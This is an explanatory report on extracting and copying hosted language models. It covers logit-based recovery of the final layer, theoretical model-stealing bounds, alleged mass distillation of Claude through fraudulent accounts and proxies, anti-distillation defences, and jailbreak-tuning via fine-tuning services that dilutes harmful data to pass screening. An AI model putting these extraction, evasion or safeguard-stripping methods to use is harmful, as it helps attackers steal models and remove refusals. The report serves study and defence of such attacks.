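The researchers had OpenAI's permission. They did not extract the last layers of the three newer models because they wanted to keep those weights secure. They also deleted the data they had collected. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct but asked the researchers not to publish the two for gpt-3.5-turbo.

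The experiment doesn't show whether a real attacker would have escaped notice, because OpenAI knew about it. Recovering the layer of babbage took up to 40 million queries, mostly requests for very short outputs with heavily biased tokens. Ordinary customers probably do nothing like this, but a provider would have to be looking for the pattern to notice it.

The attack did not require rare skill. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently discovered nearly the same method at about the same time, and described it in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They collected almost 6,000 sets of token probabilities from another version of gpt-3.5-turbo and saw the singular values drop between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. Because developers usually choose powers of two, the researchers guessed that the true width was 4,096 and that a few hundred corrupted answers had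 inflated the estimate. Most known models of that width have around 7 billion parameters, which suggested that gpt-3.5-turbo used about that many for each token.

### How much of a model this is

The last layer holds a small share of a large model's parameters. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama model, it has 131 million (a vocabulary of 32,000 × a width of 4,096), just under 2% of the total. In the 65-billion-parameter version, its share is 0.4%. In a trillion-parameter model with a vocabulary of 100,000 and an assumed width of 16,384, it would be 0.16%.

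Carlini and colleagues see no immediate practical consequences from recovering this layer alone, although it might help with other attacks. The width also gives a clue to the model's total size, which companies often keep secret. They see no obvious way to recover the layer before it, because the calculations there are not linear.

Finlayson and colleagues consider the leak useful on balance. The set of answers that a model's last layer allows works like a signature, so customers could use it to check whether a provider had quietly retrained or replaced a model. They argue that knowing a model's width would not help a competitor improve its own model.

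### What providers changed

Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies about the attack before publishing it, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs. OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the log-probabilities its API returned. Customers could still use either feature, but an attacker could no longer combine them to recover the logits.

This made the attack more expensive without preventing it. An attacker can still raise a token's bias until the model outputs that token, and the bias required reveals the logit. The best version of this method took 3.7 queries per logit instead of 0.25, about 15 times as many. For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, Finlayson and colleagues estimated that collecting enough data to reconstruct the space of possible answers would cost $410 to $2,724 with log-probabilities and $16,384 without, which a competitor could easily afford.

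Other partial restrictions would also have left the model open to attack. Carlini and colleagues showed that if an API returned only the top token's log-probability and let customers either lower a token's logit by exactly one or leave it alone, an attacker could still calculate a logit from each query, though much less precisely. Storing the model's weights at lower precision made no meaningful difference either. A provider could disguise the model's width by adding spurious dimensions to the last layer, as the researchers did to make GPT-2 Small look 1,024 wide, but this would leave the API unchanged.

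Removing logit bias completely would have stopped the attack. Both teams recognised this but pointed out that customers have good reasons to use the feature. Carlini and colleagues suggested replacing it with a list of banned tokens, which would serve some of those customers and be much less useful to an attacker.

### What the major APIs return in 2026

According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, customers can still set a logit bias between −100 and 100 and request log-probabilities for up to 20 tokens at each position, but support varies by model, particularly among newer reasoning models. Users in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* obtained log-probabilities from several models between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, the original poster with reasoning switched off. For other GPT-5 models, the thread quotes an error message that log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning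 models". Microsoft, which also hosts OpenAI's reasoning models, has listed logit bias as unsupported for them too.

Anthropic returns less. *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists log-probabilities and logit bias as ignored in Anthropic's interface for software written for OpenAI's API. Since Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic has also rejected changes to temperature and to two related settings that limit which tokens the model can pick. Carlini and colleagues had warned that free control over such settings might leak logits through a series of queries.

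Google expanded access to Gemini's log-probabilities, then withdrew it for newer models. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced log-probabilities for Gemini models on Google's cloud service in July 2025. Users in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* later reported that the feature had worked on preview versions of Gemini 3 and 3.1 Pro, then suddenly stopped. A reply to *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* describes the lack of support as intended behaviour for all 3.X models.

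The 2024 attack would therefore fail on many of the strongest hosted models because they don't return the data it needs. Providers may not have made these changes mainly to prevent the attack, since log-probabilities also help people search for jailbreaks or train imitations. The changes also may not hide everything. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, the 2026 paper on inferring internal dimensions, is about interfaces that reveal less than OpenAI's did in 2024.

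### Limiting the number of answers or their content

Ordinary query limits would have done little against this attack. At Claude Fable 5.2's lowest standard limit of 4,000 requests a minute, one account could make 40 million queries in a week, enough to recover babbage's last layer. The estimated 400 million queries for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct would take one account 69 days, or ten accounts a week. To slow the attack 15-fold, about as much as OpenAI's change did, a provider would have to limit every customer to about 270 requests a minute, and an attacker could undo that by using 15 times as many accounts.

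Restricting what the answers contain is much harder to get around than limiting the number of queries. If the provider removes logit bias, opening more accounts does not help an attacker, and customers who never used the feature are unaffected.

A provider can also cap the number of logit-bias queries for any one prompt, which Carlini and colleagues considered as a way to prevent an attacker from collecting enough logits. The cap could not depend on the model's real width, because an attacker could then infer the width from the cap. The provider would also have to count queries across all customers, since an attacker could otherwise divide them among accounts, and keeping this shared record creates privacy risks.

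Google has used a simpler cap. In the forum thread *Get logprobs at output token level*, a user reports that after three calls they got an error message about a daily maximum for requests with log-probabilities. At three a day, 40 million queries would take one account 13 million days. A limit on the number of requests can therefore stop the extraction if it is extremely strict and applies only to the revealing feature. But the user called the feature "unusable", and for developers who needed log-probabilities, the cap was almost as bad as removing them.

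For last-layer extraction, then, restricting content did more than ordinary limits on the number of queries could have done. It worked because the attack needed a feature that most customers can probably do without. The provider has no such feature to remove if an attacker can learn what they want from the model's ordinary text.

### Copying the whole behaviour, in theory

Theorists have studied whether an attacker could copy everything a language model does, not only its last layer. The copy would be a program that generates the same texts with nearly the same probabilities, but it wouldn't need the same weights.

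*Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (Liu and Moitra, 2024) assumes that an attacker can submit any opening and receive a random continuation as ordinary text, without log-probabilities. It defines a model's rank using one table for each length of opening. Each table has a column for every possible opening of that length, a row for every possible continuation, and in each cell the probability of that continuation after that opening. A model has rank S if none of these tables has a rank above S. S numbers are then enough to summarise everything about an opening that affects what comes next.

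They prove that an attacker can copy any such model with a number of queries that is polynomial in the rank S, the vocabulary size, the length of the texts and 1/η. Here η is the largest difference allowed between the probabilities that the original and the copy give to any event. The method finds a small set of openings for each length and describes every other opening as a combination of them. Small errors in these combinations could grow exponentially as the copy generates a text, so the method solves an optimisation problem after each token to limit them.

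The theorem makes the demanding assumption that the rank is low. Hidden Markov models, an old kind of language model, meet it. They move at random between a fixed number of internal states, producing a token in each, and are too simple to write meaningful text. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) uses an assumption that fits modern models better. Its table has a row for each opening and a column for each continuation paired with a possible next token. Each cell contains that token's logit after the opening and the continuation.

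If the table covered only the token immediately after the opening, its rank would be at most h because of the shape of the last layer. Nothing in a model's design guarantees this bound for longer continuations, but earlier research found that the table has approximately low rank in a wide range of modern models. Golowich and colleagues prove that an attacker can learn the model with polynomially many queries if the approximation is good enough.

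Each of those queries has to return the logit of every token in the vocabulary. None of the interfaces described above does this, and the changes since 2024 have made it harder for an attacker to reconstruct all the logits.

The approximation's error also has to fall quickly as the permitted rank d increases. The proof needs the average error to be as small as 1/d^C for some large constant C, but on OLMo2-1b, an open model with a billion parameters, the researchers measured a decline of only about 1/d^0.1. At that rate, halving the error takes a rank 1,024 times as high. They present this exponent as the only way their assumption differs from what they observed, but the difference is large, and the guarantee does not yet apply to real models.

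They also tried a simplified version of the algorithm on TinyStories-8M, a very small model that writes children's stories. With a rank of 4,000, the copy produced readable sentences, including one about a baby bear who "soundly looked down the newspaper". This shows that the approach can capture some real language, but it is far from copying a model that people would pay to use.

The word "polynomial" in these theorems means only that the number of queries grows no faster than some fixed power of the quantities involved. The main statements of both results don't specify the power, which greatly affects the cost. For a rank of 4,096, a vocabulary of 100,000 and texts of 1,000 tokens, the product of the three is about 4 × 10^11. Anthropic charges $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5, so that many queries with one-token answers would cost about $10 million, excluding the charge for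 input. An attack that needed the square of that number would still be polynomial, but it would cost about $4 × 10^18, tens of thousands of times the yearly output of the world economy.

In theory, an attacker gains a lot by choosing the queries. Theorists believe that some models, even with a logit rank of only 2, are computationally intractable to learn from random samples of their output, but an attacker who chooses the queries can learn the same models in polynomial time. A provider cannot remove this advantage without preventing customers from writing their own prompts.

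### Counting the bits in a trillion weights

A simple count gives the minimum number of tokens needed to copy every weight exactly. Suppose a model has 10^12 parameters and stores each in 8 bits, for a total of 8 × 10^12 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most log2(100,000) bits, or 16.6. The attacker therefore needs at least

8 × 10^12 / 16.6 ≈ 4.8 × 10^11 tokens

At $25 per million, the roughly 480 billion tokens required would cost about $12 million. This estimate uses the counting argument that Głuch and Urbanke applied to classifiers. One account with a monthly spending cap of $200,000, the highest in Anthropic's standard tiers, would take five years to buy that many tokens, while 60 such accounts would take a month.

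Real text carries far less than 16.6 bits per token. If each token gave the attacker only two new bits, the cost would rise to $100 million. Log-probabilities would lower it. If each position came with 20 tokens and their log-probabilities, with each value accurate to the 23 bits that Carlini and colleagues achieved for logits, it could carry roughly 800 bits rather than 16.6. The minimum would then fall to 10 billion tokens, or $250,000. By this measure, withholding log-probabilities raises the minimum almost 50-fold, while a rate limit doesn't change it.

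The count assumes that the weights could be any of the 2^(8 × 10^12) possible settings, all equally likely. Trained weights have patterns, and an attacker who knew some of them would need fewer bits. An attacker who sees only answers also cannot determine the exact weights, because different weights can give identical answers, as the unknown matrix G shows. The $12 million is therefore a minimum for recovering the exact weights without prior knowledge of them, and it does not apply to making a copy that behaves in much the same way.

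No known method comes near this minimum for a whole model. Attackers already use their queries efficiently when recovering the logits that reveal the last layer. Without log-probabilities, the best attack by Carlini and colleagues needed less than twice the minimum number of queries from a similar counting argument. To recover the rest of the model, an attacker would have to work backwards through dozens of nonlinear layers without seeing the intermediate results. Nobody has published a way to do this for a large language model, so more queries would not help.

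Stealing the weights directly avoids this problem. The same 8 × 10^12 bits make a one-terabyte file, which a thief could copy in a little over two hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

Most people who want to copy a model don't need its exact weights or identical answers to every input. A competitor may be satisfied with a model that programs about as well as the original, and can try to get one by training another model on the original's answers.

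## Copying capabilities through mass querying

In distillation, a competitor trains its own model (the student) on the answers of a hosted model (the teacher). The student needs many answers, so query limits should hinder distillation more than most other attacks.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges (prompts with their answers) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

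The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each. If each answer had 2,000 tokens, one account could complete that many in about 13 minutes under Claude Fable 5.2's lowest standard limit of 100,000 output tokens a minute. If Anthropic had instead set a lifetime cap of 335 exchanges per account, the three companies could have collected the same data with 48,000 accounts, while anyone who regularly used Claude for programming would soon have reached the cap.

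The average doesn't show how much a single account could have collected, because some accounts probably made far more than 670 exchanges and bans may have cut others short. But copiers with this many accounts don't need to collect much through each one.

The companies used proxy services, which resell access to Claude in places where Anthropic doesn't offer it, including China. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the prompts used for copying with those of unrelated customers. These services also spread requests across Anthropic's API and other companies' cloud platforms. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place.

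Anthropic found the campaigns by looking for patterns across accounts. A prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts are suspicious. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and coordinated their timing. Request metadata from Moonshot's campaign matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release.

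### Larger campaigns by the summer

In June, Ofonagoro (2026) reported a much larger case in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. By September, Anthropic had raised its count for Alibaba to over 151 million exchanges. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic also accuses six other Chinese companies and gives totals for four of them.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges |
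|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

These add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly 12 times the February total. Some of the increase may come from better detection.

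Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of about 860 per account, or one every 100 seconds. Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, but Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

Other campaigns used each account even less. Zhipu put about 770,000 exchanges through one process in ten days while rotating through 273 accounts, an average of about 280 per account per day. Xiaomi's accounts averaged about 13 a day.

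The method with the lightest use per account is probably also the hardest to detect. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot silently forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude, showed them the answers as if its own model, Kimi, had written them, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. In one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, fewer than six per account per day. Real customers' requests vary naturally, so they would lack much of the repetition that exposed the February campaigns. Any paying Kimi customers would also have helped cover the cost of the queries.

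According to Anthropic, DeepSeek forwarded some of its users' requests in the same way, while Xiaomi saved conversations between its users and its own model and replayed them through Claude. Some of this traffic contained names, company data and working passwords, so Anthropic's complaint is partly about the privacy of the accused companies' customers.

A copier can also get a model's outputs without querying it. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors, who had got them from intermediaries that log their customers' conversations. Anthropic alleges that MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company to collect such exchanges. A query limit cannot directly restrict someone who buys transcripts. The provider has to find the intermediary, whose customers may be using Claude for ordinary work. The intermediary can also sell the same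 transcripts to several companies.

On September 8, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made similar accusations in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026). It alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness.

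The agencies describe a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations" and other services that hide who is sending a request. Copiers switch automatically between these routes when a provider blocks one. They also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers.

The advisory recommends that companies look for suspicious prompts, accounts and networks, including new accounts that immediately use their full allowance. It also recommends that they subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers and compare records with other model providers and cloud platforms. Comparing records seems the most useful of these measures against a campaign like Moonshot's, because an account that makes six requests a day gives a provider little to notice.

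### How strong the accusations are

Anthropic and the agencies both have interests at stake. Anthropic competes with the accused companies and supports US restrictions on chip exports to China. In February it argued that distillation strengthened the case for these restrictions, because copying on this scale needs advanced chips and because people wrongly took the progress of Chinese models as proof that the restrictions had failed. The agencies, whose job includes protecting American technological leadership, present distillation as a threat to it.

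Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence because it consists of private logs. Anthropic says it is highly confident in its attributions, and in some cases other companies saw the same groups on their own platforms. The agencies name five of the seven companies in Anthropic's September report. This supports the accusations if the agencies had their own evidence, but they may have relied partly on what Anthropic and other American companies told them.

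Some details in the advisory are hard to reconcile. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and neither Claude Sonnet 4.5 nor GPT-5 was available before August 2025. DeepSeek might have used them for later versions of V3, in which case the advisory has the dates wrong. Its list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away.

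When TechInformed covered the February accusations, none of the three accused companies had responded publicly or answered journalists' questions. In 2025, DeepSeek's researchers had rebutted earlier accusations about R1 (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026, *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*).

Anthropic points out that leading companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones, and the agencies call the technique legitimate and useful. Anthropic and the agencies object to copying without permission, through false identities and stolen payment details, from a service that does not sell to China. How much the copiers gained is a separate question, which Interconnects, a newsletter about language models, treated as the core one in February.

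### What a campaign costs

The fees for a campaign depend mostly on how long the exchanges are. Suppose each exchange has 4,000 input tokens at $5 per million and 2,000 output tokens at $25 per million, the output price Anthropic charges for Claude Opus 5. At the resulting 7 cents per exchange, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February account would have cost about $10,500, and all 16 million about $1.1 million. Alibaba's 151 million would have cost about $10.6 million.

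Exchanges in which the model works on a large software project can be much longer. At 50,000 input and 5,000 output tokens each, Alibaba's exchanges would have cost about $57 million. The actual bill may have been well below either figure, because a shared subscription costs the same however much its users use it, up to its limits, and someone else pays when a copier uses a stolen card or API key.

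Developers seldom publish the full cost of training a frontier model. As a rough guide, 100,000 advanced chips running for 100 days at $4 an hour each would cost $960 million, before salaries, experiments and failed runs. Alibaba's fees would be 1% to 6% of that. Anthropic would have to charge about 90 times as much for the lower estimate of those fees to match the cost of the training run, and it would lose its ordinary customers long before prices rose that far.

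Query fees look larger beside the $5.6 million that DeepSeek has quoted for training V3. The NSA, CISA and FBI call that figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data obtained by distillation. But at 7 cents per exchange, DeepSeek would have needed 80 million exchanges to double the figure, and Anthropic's February count was 150,000. The agencies may mean a much larger amount of data taken from several companies, or what it would have cost DeepSeek to create equally good data itself.

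Distillation replaces only part of a training run. The copier still has to pretrain a base model, or find a good enough open one, and pay for the computing needed to train it on the target model's answers. Distillation saves the copier part of the research, experiments and data that go into turning a base model into a capable assistant.

Accounts add little to the cost of mass querying. At $5 each, the 24,000 accounts in the February campaigns would have cost $120,000, about a tenth of the estimated fees. Identity checks that raised the price to $50 would have roughly doubled the total cost. Alibaba made many more exchanges per account, so even 10,000 accounts at $50 each would have added about 5% to the lower estimate of its fees.

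Spending limits could have hindered Alibaba somewhat. At 7 cents per exchange, an account with a $500 monthly cap can make about 7,100 exchanges a month, or about 240 a day. With that cap, Alibaba would have needed about 12,600 accounts rather than 3,500 to keep up its peak rate for a month, but one proxy network had more than 20,000.

### What the student learns

Distillation can transfer a great deal of skill when the task is narrow and the student model already has a good base. In January 2025, DeepSeek fine-tuned several smaller open models on about 800,000 examples prepared largely with its R1 model. R1 solved 79.8% of the problems on AIME, an American school mathematics competition. A student model with 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth as many as R1, solved 72.6%. DeepSeek also trained the same base model without a teacher, using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts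 problems with checkable answers and training makes successful attempts more likely. That version solved 47.0%.

Javaheri and colleagues found the opposite when they compared several open models on school and competition mathematics. With the same questions for both methods, reinforcement learning beat distillation in all but one case. Their teacher models had at most 14 billion parameters and were much weaker than R1, which may explain the difference, since a student can learn more from a teacher that is far ahead of it.

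In experiments limited to models with up to 3 billion parameters, distillation followed by reinforcement learning gave the best results. Distillation increased the range of problems that a student model could solve given many attempts, and reinforcement learning then made the model more likely to succeed on the first attempt. If the same holds for larger models, stolen answers give a copier a better starting point, and much of the remaining improvement comes from reinforcement learning on the copier's own computers.

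Anthropic says its own research found significant gains in coding, reasoning and tool use from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but its September report gives no scores. The agencies go further and call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' AI development, largely because of the campaigns' scale, which is a poor measure of their effect. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples are about half of one per cent of Alibaba's exchanges, and later exchanges probably teach less than the first ones. Some exchanges may also add nothing new to the training data. Zhipu, for example, used most of its exchanges in one ten-day period to clean up answers it had already collected. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure distillation's role in China's AI sector as a whole.

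The owner of a student model has complete control over it, as does someone who holds stolen weights. The student lacks the classifiers and monitoring around the teacher, and it refuses dangerous requests only if its developer trains it to. Anthropic reports that a student can gain dangerous abilities from exchanges that contain little about dangerous subjects.

Stolen weights would give an attacker all of the model's abilities at once, including those nobody thought to ask about. A model trained on the original's answers learns mainly what the prompts cover, and a weak base model limits how much it can learn. Someone with stolen weights needs enough hardware to run the model, while a copier needs enough to train one. Copying also takes longer, and a provider that notices in time can interrupt the campaign before it has produced much. But a copier with working accounts can start on the provider's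 next model the day it comes out, while a thief would have to break in again.

### Hiding or altering the reasoning

Anthropic's September report describes repeated attempts to obtain Claude's reasoning, which teaches a student model more than the answers alone. One company sent over 12,000 requests, each using a different technique. Nearly all the techniques failed, but the company then used the few that worked in a larger campaign. At 7 cents per request, the test would have cost about $840.

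Removing the reasoning does protect some abilities. *DistillGuard* (2026) tested nine versions of various defences on three benchmarks, with a 14-billion-parameter teacher and a 7-billion-parameter student. A score of 1 means the student learned as much as it would have from an undefended teacher. Removing the reasoning lowered the score to 0.46 on a set of mathematics problems. The other 26 combinations scored between 0.93 and 1.03, including removal of the reasoning on the other two benchmarks. One of those tests programming, which is among the abilities that those behind the 2026 campaigns wanted most. The results may not apply elsewhere, because the copier made no attempt to get around the defences and the teacher and student came from the same family of models.

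Most providers hide a model's full reasoning and show customers a summary, which helps people check answers but also helps copiers. Javaheri and colleagues had a weak model write out approximate reasoning based on the summaries and the final answers. These reconstructions only had to be about as useful for training as the hidden original, even if they didn't match it. After reinforcement learning, student models that had trained on the reconstructions improved about as much as those that had trained on the full reasoning. The researchers demonstrated the attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. They conclude that a defence probably won't work if it reveals enough to reconstruct the reasoning approximately.

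A provider can also show the reasoning but alter it to make it less useful for training. Antidistillation sampling, a well-known method, changes the teacher model's choice of tokens so that training on the output harms a student model. Javaheri and colleagues tried it at three strengths, which lowered the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. All three harmed the student at first. After reinforcement learning, the students from the two milder versions had almost caught up with a student whose teacher had no defence. Only the strongest version still had an effect, but it damaged the teacher too badly for any company to sell it.

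Copiers can also weaken this defence without reinforcement learning. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), antidistillation sampling lowered a student's accuracy on school mathematics by 23 percentage points, to 34%, when the copier used the answers without reweighting them. When the copier gave more weight to the more useful answers, the student reached 52%, only 5 points below its accuracy without the defence. The defence also lowered the teacher's accuracy by about 5 points. A second defence did slightly better against reweighting, lowering the student's accuracy by 7 points and the teacher's by about 6.

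*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes a method that rewrites a teacher model's reasoning after it is produced. The method hurt stronger student models more than weaker ones, which is encouraging because the companies accused in 2026 have strong models. But *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) warns that a defence can work under one set of assumptions about what the copier does and fail under another, so tests that leave these assumptions unstated tend to make defences look better than they are. The rewriting method can also hide a watermark in the text, which could help a provider prove that a student had trained on its answers, though it would not prevent the copying.

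The agencies advise altering answers only for suspected copiers, which would spare most customers. But a customer suspected by mistake would be worse off than if the provider had blocked the request, because a subtly worse program is harder to notice than a block. Copiers may also notice the changes, since the most advanced ones, according to the advisory, already test the quality of the answers they receive to detect such countermeasures.

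Comparing the reasoning of different models has not settled who copied whom. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) recovers hidden reasoning from commercial models and compares it with the reasoning of recent open ones. It concludes that the comparison "cannot causally establish distillation", partly because the set of problems was small and unrepresentative.

### After providers stepped up blocking

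In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new measures had cut how much of Claude's reasoning copiers collected by about 90% to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the number of reasoning tokens extracted was "10 to 100 times lower than it was before".

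Anthropic achieved this without tightening rate limits for everyone. It uses classifiers to look for requests that try to extract reasoning, and it has restricted the transfer of reasoning records between conversations, accounts and models. Since August 31, new API accounts have been unable to edit certain earlier parts of a conversation, which copiers had done to make Claude reveal its reasoning. Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them so that it can act against them together, and it can demand proof of identity from accounts that show signs of resale. It does impose stricter usage limits on some accounts, but only after they have repeatedly tried to extract reasoning.

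Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that Anthropic has closed tens of thousands of accounts, often less than two hours after a campaign began. A copier working at Alibaba's peak rate could still collect a useful amount in two hours, about 250,000 exchanges, which is more than the 150,000 Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. But the copier would then need new accounts for every two hours of work, and would have to keep them from resembling the ones Anthropic had just closed.

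The reduction is Anthropic's own estimate and could miss extraction that Anthropic failed to detect. According to Radar Digital, Anthropic admits that no very skilled and determined copier has yet tried to defeat all the new measures together, and that it doesn't know how long the improvement will last. The measurement also excludes ordinary answers. If the results of Javaheri and colleagues hold for larger models, a copier could use summaries and answers to make up for much of the lost reasoning.

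The measures cause some problems for legitimate customers. Anthropic puts the classifiers' false alarm rate below 0.1%, which could mean up to a million wrongly blocked requests in every billion. Since September 24, it has charged for some requests that it blocks before Claude responds, including some it suspects of distillation. Some developers also had to update their software to work with the new restrictions.

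Zhipu's case suggests that when one model's safeguards stop copiers, they may turn to models with weaker ones. According to Anthropic's September report, Zhipu first tried to copy the hacking abilities of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's best generally available model at the time, but gave up on it because its stronger safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu's employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, because they judged the safeguards on both to be weaker. They used the other company's model as the main teacher and Opus mostly to grade its answers.

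## Fine-tuning through a provider, and training an open model on a hosted one's answers

The companies accused of copying Claude collected millions of answers because they wanted models that were good at many things. Someone who only wants help with a dangerous project may need far fewer. Two methods give such a person more than ordinary queries do, without access to the hosted model's weights. They can have the provider fine-tune the model on examples that weaken its refusals, or they can train an open model on a hosted model's harmless answers, which can also improve the open model's answers to dangerous questions.

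### Fine-tuning as a service

Companies mostly use fine-tuning to make a model write in a particular format or do a narrow task more reliably. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a customer must supply at least 10 examples and should start with about 50.

The customer doesn't get the new weights. Microsoft, for example, doesn't let customers download models they fine-tune through its serverless API service. But customers choose the training data, which was a serious weakness in the early services. According to a policy brief from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, the 2023 attack that needed only ten examples removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards for less than $0.20, and fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. Some providers have since started screening the examples customers upload.

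### What jailbreak-tuning achieved

In *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025), Murphy, Bowen and colleagues tested how much protection such screening gives. They attacked the strongest models that three companies let customers fine-tune, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 2.0 Flash, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. Customers could fine-tune Claude only through Amazon's cloud platform, Bedrock, which AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) describes as the only fully managed service for doing so. OpenAI and Bedrock screened the training data, but Google's Vertex AI did not.

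Jailbreak-tuning trains a model to be vulnerable to a particular jailbreak prompt, which the attacker adds to later requests. The main experiments used 100 harmful examples, mixed with many more harmless ones to pass the screening.

Murphy and colleagues scored answers for harmfulness from 0 to 1, using the same measure as TamperBench. The strongest kind of jailbreak-tuning raised the score to 0.8 or more on every model they fully tested. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on harmful examples without a jailbreak prompt produced a score of about 0.35. Several well-known jailbreak prompts, used without any fine-tuning, scored below 0.6 on Gemini 2.0 Flash and below 0.5 on the other models.

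The attack was also cheap, costing $50 for an average job on a closed model. Hadetskyi and colleagues needed a comparable sum, about $100 of computing, to edit an average open model. An average job on a closed model took between 1.5 and 4 hours, but the attack on GPT-4.1 took less than an hour, including ten minutes of an engineer's time. In further tests on two small open models, as few as ten harmful examples could remove refusals almost completely.

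Fine-tuning did little damage to the abilities of three of the four OpenAI models tested, which scored about as well as before on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The fourth, GPT-4.1 mini, scored worse.

The results for Google's models suggest that screening has some value even when it fails to block an attack, because it forces the attacker to dilute the harmful data. Vertex AI did not screen the data, so the researchers could also train Gemini on harmful examples alone. Compared with training on diluted data, this raised the harmfulness of Gemini 1.5 Flash by around 50 percentage points, depending on the jailbreak, but raised the harmfulness of 2.0 Flash by only 10 to 20. Screening would therefore have protected 1.5 Flash considerably more than 2.0 Flash.

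The harmfulness score doesn't depend on whether an answer is correct, so a score near 1 shows that a model is willing to help, but not that its help would work. The researchers tested only questions and answers, not long tasks in which a model uses tools. They still conclude that companies should treat releasing any model that customers can fine-tune as also releasing a version without safeguards.

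### The checks that remain with the provider

A provider can intervene before training, between training and release, and while the customer is using the model.

Microsoft screens the training data automatically and stops the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity. The customer gets a message naming the kinds of harm detected and pays nothing for the failed job. This is fair to honest customers, but it also lets an attacker learn without charge which data will pass. A provider could reduce the problem by counting rejected files against the account, much as it counts flagged queries.

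Screening also stops some legitimate work. In the forum thread *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer reports that OpenAI rejected a training file for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o models as unsafe. The customer had checked the file with OpenAI's own moderation model and found nothing harmful, and OpenAI accepted the same file for fine-tuning GPT-3.5.

After training, Microsoft tests the new model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it. OpenAI also runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models, according to its *Safety checks*. These checks can go wrong. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reports that a model for planning data analysis failed OpenAI's tests, although an earlier model trained on the same data had passed. A reply in the thread says that OpenAI has changed its system to stop this happening again.

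A standard safety test can easily miss a deliberate attack, because the model may refuse harmful requests unless they contain the jailbreak or code it was trained on. Screening training examples one at a time can also fail if each looks harmless. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) therefore gave an AI agent access to the training data, the original model and the fine-tuned one. The agent could look for suspicious patterns in the data, then test whether the fine-tuned model responded to them. It then scored the fine-tuning job's risk from 0 to 10.

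The researchers tested the agent on eight attacks from earlier research, none of which basic content moderation could detect, and five harmless fine-tuning jobs. With all its tools, the agent caught 56.2% of the attacks at a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms. Running a standard set of harmful requests, without looking at the data, caught 19.4%. The agent did best where it could work out the attack from the examples. In some cases it learned a secret code from the data, asked the model a harmful question in that code and decoded the answer.

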